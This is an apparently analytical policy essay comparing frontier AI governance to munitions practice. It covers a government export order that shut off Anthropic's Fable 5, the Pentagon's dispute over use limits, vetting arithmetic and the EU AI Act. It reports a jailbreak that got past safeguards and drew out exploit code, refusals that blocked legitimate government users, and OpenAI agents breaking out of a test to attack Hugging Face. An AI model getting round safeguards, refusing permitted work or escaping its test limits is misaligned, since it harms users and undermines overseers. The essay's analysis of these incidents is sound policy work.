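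Nationality was also a crude test of who could be trusted. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, calling the order "cartoonish" because it shut out allies such as Britain. Others, including the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, thought Anthropic had invited the order. Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you.

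### What Amazon's researchers found

The order followed a report from security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the treasury secretary.

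The government considered this serious. The public heard its case mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

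Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes this. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

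These results are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. More than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, protested the shutdown on similar grounds. But the results do not show what the same technique could have drawn out of Fable 5 on a harder target. A weaker model can find the same easy flaws as a stronger one and miss the difficult ones, so the government's concern would still be reasonable if the technique also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to that class. Neither side has published the report, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

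Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. It blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure is per attempt, so a person who tried 200 times might get as many as two answers. It also does not cover jailbreaks that nobody has reported. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same department that issued the order, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they judged both extraordinarily strong.

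The repair, a new classifier, more often blocks ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused much of their defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Some of these refusals are unavoidable, because a programmer and an attacker may send the model the same request about the same code.

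In July Anthropic published a list of the requests its classifiers are meant to block, including ransomware, sabotage of power grids and other uses that help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should allow debugging and the repair of known flaws. A middle category, which Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, includes writing exploits and penetration testing, where a company pays specialists to break into its own systems. The company acknowledges that whether this work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and who authorised it. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot verify either. Anthropic expects to block such requests in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be acting in good faith.

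### Four criteria for a jailbreak

The argument in June was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone withdraws a model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic has begun to draft a common scale. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
2. Breadth: how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
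3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Anthropic's test results would put the Amazon technique at level 0 for this reason.

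Capability gain and breadth correspond roughly to severity in the munitions standard, and the other two criteria to probability. Under Anthropic's scale, the rating of a jailbreak depends on the tools available when someone assesses it, whereas an engineer rates a shell without considering what other shells can do. The company's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

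This standard makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal achieves little if attackers can use another. But it has the same weakness as Moonshot's rule for publishing K3.1 Pro, because it loosens whenever a stronger model becomes freely available.

Adding up the scores can also understate a serious risk. A technique known to only one hostile team and useful against only one target would score low on discoverability and breadth, even if that target were a national power grid. The munitions standard guards against this by setting a minimum rating for potentially fatal hazards. Anthropic's draft instead relies on assessors to notice such cases and raise the level.

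CNAS proposes similar criteria and usefully adds one, depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. It also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and judge its severity. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could grade a flaw in its own product, and it would lose money by grading severely. An outside assessor would have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed about facts that a few days of joint testing might have settled.

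### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence from one company without first making a public rule. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner.

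An export licence requirement applies only if something is exported. The weights are the easiest legal case because they are an identifiable piece of technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order therefore had to treat access to the running model as an export, and the regulations offer little support for that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers sending an item out of the country and deemed exports of technology or source code, but not deemed exports of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. *§ 734.15* (2016), as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an exchange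 of either in speech or writing. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only an answer, which reveals nothing directly about the weights or the code.

The bureau, which runs Commerce's export controls, had also taken the opposite position for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. A provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries build missiles. In 2014 the bureau applied the same reasoning to programs that foreign customers run on American servers. Many cloud companies built their businesses on these opinions, which makes it less surprising that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

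Members of Congress seem to have thought that the department lacked this power. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. The vote is not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has, but it counts against the government's position.

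Commerce could reply that access to a model slowly releases its technology, because a competitor can copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough work. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a release of technology.

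The government has a better argument about the answers themselves. Export law covers information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In its 2014 *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that no software is exported when a foreigner runs a program on an American server, but added that there "may be export of technology". Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. Working with an expert on arms export rules, the testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

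On this view the provider is the exporter, because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards apply. Civil liability is strict, so a provider could be liable even for an answer that a user obtained with a jailbreak. The exemption for published information would not always help, because a reply written for one person is not a publication, and a model can combine public facts into guidance that has not been published.

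But this argument supports a much narrower order than Lutnick's, one covering answers that contain controlled information. A provider could try to comply by blocking those answers for everyone, as Fable 5's classifiers already attempt to do. Lutnick's letter named the two models but identified no controlled item that their answers might help someone make. To justify shutting out every foreigner, the government would have to show that the classifiers failed too often to be relied on, and it and Anthropic disagreed about that.

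Even a narrow rule would push providers towards checking nationality, because the law treats recipients differently by nationality and location. In an example from Just Security, sending the same information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, sending it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden altogether. Users can also lie about where they live and hide their location.

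No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that the company dropped the case when access returned. In November the department issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power, according to Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026). Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig had already advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

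### Soldiers, blasters and security researchers

Nationality is only one thing a provider might check. Armies and explosives regulators have long decided who may handle dangerous items, and AI companies have recently started their own vetting programmes.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What is checked | Control after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons issued by the US Army | Serving soldiers assigned a weapon | Criminal record, including domestic violence; training and marksmanship | Armory logs, regular counts, superior officers, military law |
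| US federal explosives licences and permits | Applicants aged 21 or over who are not in a barred group | Fingerprints and background of the people in charge; background of employees who handle explosives; storage | Purchase records, inspections, a duty to report theft within 24 hours |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Cyber defenders and infrastructure providers that Anthropic selects | Described publicly only in general terms | Records kept for 30 days; Anthropic can end access |
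| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals who prove their identity; teams whose employers apply; some researchers by invitation | Identity and, for the most permissive models, defensive work | Usage rules and automated monitoring |

The Army does the most checking, both before and after it gives a soldier a weapon. A soldier has to show that he can handle a rifle safely before he carries one. Federal law bars anyone convicted of domestic violence, including soldiers, from having a gun, so a commander has to take back a soldier's weapon after such a conviction. The soldier also stays under military discipline, which an AI company cannot reproduce for customers it has never met.

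Explosives licensing is a closer parallel because it covers civilians who need a dangerous product for ordinary work such as quarrying and demolition. Before the Safe Explosives Act of 2002 took effect in 2003, an American could generally buy explosives in his home state without a federal permit. The Act bars felons, fugitives, unlawful drug users and most foreigners who are not permanent residents, among others. It therefore also uses nationality, but as one test among several, and applies the tests before anyone receives the product. Applicants can read the list of disqualifying facts and can appeal if the government turns them down.

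OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 for people whose security work its safeguards might otherwise interrupt. As with explosives licensing, a person can apply and prove who they are. The usage rules still forbid approved users from stealing data, making malware and testing systems without authorisation. Glasswing began more like an invitation list. At the June launch, Anthropic said it planned a broader scheme to which security organisations could apply, and a separate one for biologists. The biologists would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones. It is sensible to give each group only the ability its work requires, much as a quarry's explosives permit does not cover military weapons.

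When a company selects its own users, the government may disagree about whom to trust. Semafor reported that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications provider. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the company made a mistake or officials were too cautious. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that such arrangements make companies the gatekeepers of strategically important technology, even though their commercial interests may differ from the public's. A provider earns money from each customer it admits, an incentive that a regulator licensing explosives does not have, although the regulator may be slow.

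None of the AI schemes fully solves the authorisation problem. Even a genuine penetration tester could point the model at a network whose owner never hired her. To prevent this, the provider would also have to check that she is authorised to test each target, for example by asking its owner. Such checks are practical for a few thousand professionals doing large jobs but would be too burdensome for every programmer who wants help with a bug.

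### Screening 100 million users

Checks that work for a few thousand people can become almost useless for the general public. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million users, 1,000 of them malicious, and screens them with a test that catches 99 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the innocent ones. That would be remarkably good for any test of intentions.

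Malicious users caught: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

Innocent users flagged: 99,999,000 × 0.01 = 999,990

The provider now has about a million people on its list, and roughly one in 1,000 of them is malicious. Banning them all would shut out almost a million innocent people. Investigating each one for ten minutes first would take about 167,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 80 people. Either way, the screen missed ten malicious users.

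Most people on the list would be innocent because malicious users are so rare. To bring the innocent share down to half, the screen would have to flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. A second test with the same error rates would cut the innocent people on the list to about 10,000 and leave 980 of the malicious ones, provided it made its mistakes independently. But two tests that rely on the same evidence, such as a foreign internet address, will tend to be wrong about the same people, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. The same limit applies in fuze engineering when failures aren't independent.

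The same arithmetic applies to safety classifiers, which screen requests instead of people. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Wrongly blocking a request usually does much less harm than wrongly banning an account, especially if a weaker model answers instead. This is a good reason to screen the public by what they ask and to require identity checks only for the abilities that classifiers would otherwise block.

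The numbers are different when the screen covers only a small tier of users. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access without the cybersecurity safeguards and 100 of them are malicious. That share is much higher than among the general public, because such access attracts people who want to misuse it. The same screen catches 99 of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Staff can call all 198, speak to their employers and ask for evidence of past work. An innocent applicant who has to wait a week can use the ordinary model in the meantime.

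If one malicious applicant gets through, that person has the model without its main protection. Mistakes in a small tier are therefore fewer but more serious, so the provider needs to keep monitoring the people it has approved. Approving whole organisations adds risk. If 100 institutions each give 1,000 employees access, 100,000 people can use the model. If those employees were malicious at the same rate as users of the invented public service, one in 100,000, the provider should expect one malicious user among them. An outsider could also steal any other employee's password. Individual accounts, strong login checks and records of use serve the same purpose for a hosted model as custody receipts do for ammunition, and they let the provider identify whose access to cut off.

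A provider also needs to build such a tier before an emergency. CNAS lists restricting access to verified users among the possible responses to a serious jailbreak, and Rasser proposes narrower access as a step between a simple repair and a full shutdown. In June, Anthropic could fall back on its Glasswing partners for Mythos 5 once the government agreed. It had no similar group for Fable 5, and no company could verify the identities of all its public users in one evening.

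### When others offer the same ability

Vetting protects the public only to the extent that people who fail it cannot get what they want elsewhere. For example, Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols made the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 mostly from farm fertiliser, which anyone could buy without an explosives licence. Licensing still has some value in such cases, because substitutes are often less convenient and a would-be bomber looking for them may make mistakes or attract attention.

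In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a similar argument about the June order. He believes the danger from such models is real, but thinks that restricting one of them only creates friction and gains time. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded in a simulated multi-step cyberattack in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, in two. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the order, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Krikorian concedes that none of this proves the other models are equal to Mythos.

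Ten attempts are too few to rank two models that close together, so the comparison shows only that the gap on that test was probably not enormous. A restricted model may still be much better at the hardest tasks, where a skilled attacker would gain most. Vetting also gives defenders time, which some can use better than others. Firefox's developers used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, however, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched only 97. If nobody fixes the software before attackers get an equally good model, restricting access only delays the attacks.

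Vetting continues to delay legitimate users even as it becomes less useful. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a small hospital abroad, may have no employer or contract that a provider recognises, and so may wait longest for access. That delay can be justified while the restricted model is well ahead of freely available ones, because vetting keeps it from criminals. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, criminals can use that instead, and the checks delay only people who still apply for access. A provider could reduce this harm by comparing each restricted ability with the best freely available model every few months, and moving it into the public version once the difference has gone. Explosives regulators seldom need to do this, because explosives do not become obsolete within a year.

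## A single owner: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

Vetting determines who may use a model, but someone still has to decide what an approved user may do with it. With munitions, the buyer decides. When the United States buys a missile, it owns the missile, chooses the target and answers for the result. A foreign buyer may have to accept conditions, but the seller's government sets them, not the manufacturer. In 2022, for example, Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for the same freedom with an AI model that it has with missiles, and Anthropic refused to give up two limits.

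### The dispute in 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The military later got Claude Gov, versions built for national security customers. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. For more than a year the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, did not treat these limits as a danger. The Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

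The Department changed its position in the autumn of 2025, when it began negotiating with Anthropic over GenAI.mil, the Department's internal AI platform. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the new position policy by requiring every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". He gave officials 180 days to add the wording, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

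Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces, while using the Act implies that it is essential to them.

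Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In a preliminary ruling in March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never given this designation to an American company.

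Hegseth's formal letters relied on a 2010 law that lets the Department exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national security system, and on a 2018 federal purchasing law that defines the risk more broadly. On the day the letters reached Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract wording and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

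Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation made under the 2010 law. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the 2018 law.

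On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its contracts, and Pentagon contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. Lin's ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use the model.

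### The argument for any lawful use

The Pentagon's argument rests on democratic accountability. Arms makers don't choose targets. Voters can remove the officials who do, and courts and legislatures can overrule them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could attach its own conditions, the military would have to fight under many different sets of private rules. People who admire Anthropic's rules might be appalled by another company's, such as a ban on using its model to defend a particular ally. The majority on the appeals court agreed that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

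The Pentagon also made a practical argument. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that a senior official said the two limits left a large grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If so, a commander might have to wait for a phone call during an attack. Anthropic says it never asked for a role in approving operations.

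Claude might also refuse a task on its own. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail. The official admitted that other companies' models were behind Claude for specialised government work, so the military could not easily guard against this by switching suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that makes itself essential to missions and then reserves control over lawful uses.

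### The argument for keeping two limits

Anthropic argued that a model's maker knows best where the model is unreliable. Amodei told the Department that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing military expertise. On that basis, the company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

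Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is closer to munitions practice than the Pentagon's argument suggests. The maker of a shell specifies which guns can fire it safely, and armies don't regard that as choosing targets. Anthropic was likewise specifying the conditions in which its model could be used safely.

But under the munitions standard, a government official can accept a known risk in writing and go ahead, so the shell's maker does not make the final decision. The precedent therefore supports the Pentagon on who decides, but it also supports Anthropic, because someone must first identify the hazard and record who accepted it. A contract that permits any lawful use amounts to accepting every hazard at once, including those nobody has identified.

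The surveillance limit is harder to defend on engineering grounds. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a question of reliability. But it also argued that lawmakers did not write existing law with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. That may well be true, but it is a policy judgment, and building a model gives a company no special authority to make it. A company may still refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

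A supplier that accepts any lawful use also accepts limits that the Pentagon partly writes and can change after the supplier signs. For example, a Pentagon directive requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, and in June Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

A Senate committee has voted to put firmer requirements into law, including human supervision, a way to stop a weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. If Congress passed them, the Pentagon's argument about elected government would be stronger, and Anthropic would have less need for its own limit.

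The Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a contract for uses that nobody could list. A missile bought to sink ships cannot be used to read email, but an agency that buys a model to summarise foreign intelligence could use it to read Americans' messages the next day without buying anything new. The Pentagon wanted the contract to permit all such uses in advance, while Anthropic wanted to exclude two.

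### Control before and after delivery

Unlike a missile, Claude is trained to decline certain requests. Those refusals are part of the same weights as the model's abilities, so a buyer can't remove them as a separate part. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The filings in the two lawsuits show fairly clearly what the company could do.

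| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to decline some requests | Anthropic trains it differently, for example to work with classified material |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful use and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the monitor cannot intervene |
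| Usage policy | Users agree to it by contract | The Department's suppliers agree to it by contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it |

Once Anthropic delivers a fixed model to the Department or one of its contractors, the company cannot read the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company can influence Claude's operation for the Department only before deployment. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Department test before anyone uses it.

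Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, so it warrants some caution. But the government had a strong incentive to show that a back door existed and produced no evidence of one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that by August the government had backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model.

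One of the Pentagon's own complaints also suggests that Anthropic could see very little of how its model was used. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations outside routine technical matters, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to this use. If the official's account is right, Anthropic asked because it had no way to find out for itself.

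Anthropic had much more control before delivery. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot rely on systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, because they were using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, but a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths whatever its cause.

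The Department can find some of these refusals by testing. If it made 3,000 realistic requests without an unexpected refusal, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar requests would be unexpectedly refused (the three-over-n rule). This is reassuring for routine analysis, but much less so for a crisis unlike anything the testers tried.

The Department's worry was reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier, including those that accept its terms. The government justified singling out Anthropic by arguing that it could not trust the company. In May its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

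The two courts largely agreed on the facts but applied different laws. The 2010 law requires a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The appeals court's majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to make it fail, even with good intentions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law did not extend to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat. Her distinction also makes sense as engineering, because a commander can plan around a limit the supplier has stated, unlike a hidden fault.

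The Department could instead have tried to buy more control. In August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems, but within five months it was in dispute with Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Department's strategy as conflicted. If the Department had the right and the skill to retrain Claude, it could remove refusals itself, which would give it control much closer to a missile owner's, but it would also be responsible for any problems the retraining caused.

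### Shared control in civilian use

The military at least had a fixed copy of Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach. Most civilian customers use a hosted model, which the provider can change or withdraw long after they have built a business on it. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response to the government's order. But the provider is only one of several parties with some control.

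Suppose a hospital uses a program that drafts discharge letters, and one letter gives the wrong dose of a drug. One company developed the underlying model, and a cloud company runs it. A software firm built the program and connected it to patient records. A consultant fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the hospital's old letters. A doctor then signed the letter without checking the dose.

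Several of these parties could have prevented the mistake, but none of them sees the whole system:

- The developer knows how often the model makes things up, but may not know that a hospital uses it.
- The cloud company can cut off the service, but usually has no right to read the letters.
- The software firm knows what the program is for, but cannot inspect how the developer trained the model.
- The consultant may have weakened a safeguard without noticing.
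- The doctor sees the wrong dose, but has little idea when the program is likely to get one wrong.

A shell also has many suppliers, but the Army approves the finished product and can see every known hazard. In the hospital's case, nobody has that overview unless a contract or law requires someone to keep it.

### Duties for modifiers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must document the model and tell the firms that build on it what it can and cannot do. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must also test the model for such risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

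A firm further down the chain takes on a provider's duties if it gives a general-purpose system a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The original provider must help by supplying information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This fits the operating-envelope argument well, because the duty to assess a use falls on the firm that chose it.

The Act treats changes to the model itself differently. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The threshold spares the many small firms that adapt a model to their own documents, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous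 a change is.

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Someone who fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens therefore uses about

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

If the original training took 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, or roughly 800,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. Yet such a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The person who does it may break other laws but does not become the model's provider under the guidelines' test. The original developer remains the provider, although it may have no way of knowing about the altered copy.

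The Act would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute in any case, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop the most advanced models. The rules would apply to a company based on characteristics such as very high annual spending on AI research and development, rather than on how much computing went into a particular model or what customers use it for.

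One reason is that training computation has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, since developers can also improve a model by letting it reason longer before it answers. Another is that many risks come from company-wide decisions, such as how a developer guards model weights and uses unreleased models internally. A regulator would examine those practices much as a bank supervisor examines a whole bank without approving each loan.

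This would give civilian AI something like the Army's role with an artillery shell, because officials could question one organisation about everything it builds. It is particularly useful for risks that arise before a model has customers. But it does little about the consultant who fine-tunes a model or the hospital that misuses one, so it would have to work alongside duties like the EU's. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous ability through distillation. And American officials would have trouble examining the practices of a Chinese developer whose weights anyone can download.

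### One company in every role

California sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI developed the models, chose the task and ran the test, so there was no customer or outside modifier to share the blame. It was about as close to a single owner as an AI model is likely to have, but it still failed to keep its agents inside the test.

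Having one owner made it easier to decide whom to sue. How much it could have done to prevent the attack depends on whether the attack was foreseeable, as California claims. If it was, OpenAI could have listed it as a hazard beforehand and built stronger barriers, as a munitions engineer would. If it was not, making one company responsible for everything would have given that company a strong reason to be careful, but the company still would not have known what to guard against.

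## Who accepts the remaining risk: Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

OpenAI controlled every part of the test that went wrong in July, but someone at the company had to decide beforehand that its barriers were good enough. The US armed forces specify in writing who may accept the remaining risk from a weapon. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to accept the remaining risk from their models, although in 2026 Anthropic let an outside group examine one of its decisions.

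### Who signs for a US weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) uses the risk levels from MIL-STD-882E and assigns an official to accept the risk at each level.

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | The program manager, who runs the program | No |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
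| High | The component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a military service, or that official's counterpart for the whole Department | Yes |

The previous instruction, quoted in NDIA (2015) slides, had the same levels. In the US Navy, an assistant secretary has accepted High risks. The assistant secretary is a civilian whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

Moving the decision to a more senior official makes sense because a program manager has to deliver a weapon on time and within budget, and so has a motive to accept hazards that would be slow to fix. The senior official has less at stake in any one program and can find money for a redesign. The rule also encourages the manager to reduce a hazard, because he can then accept the remaining risk himself.

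The manager can get the same result by rating the hazard too low. Suppose a fault in a shell could kill its crew, and engineers put the probability at two in a million. The risk is Serious, so a program executive officer must accept it and the users' representative must agree. If the engineers change one assumption and get slightly less than one in a million, the risk becomes Medium and the manager can accept it alone. Nobody can measure such a small probability directly, so the choice of assumption may determine who must accept the risk.

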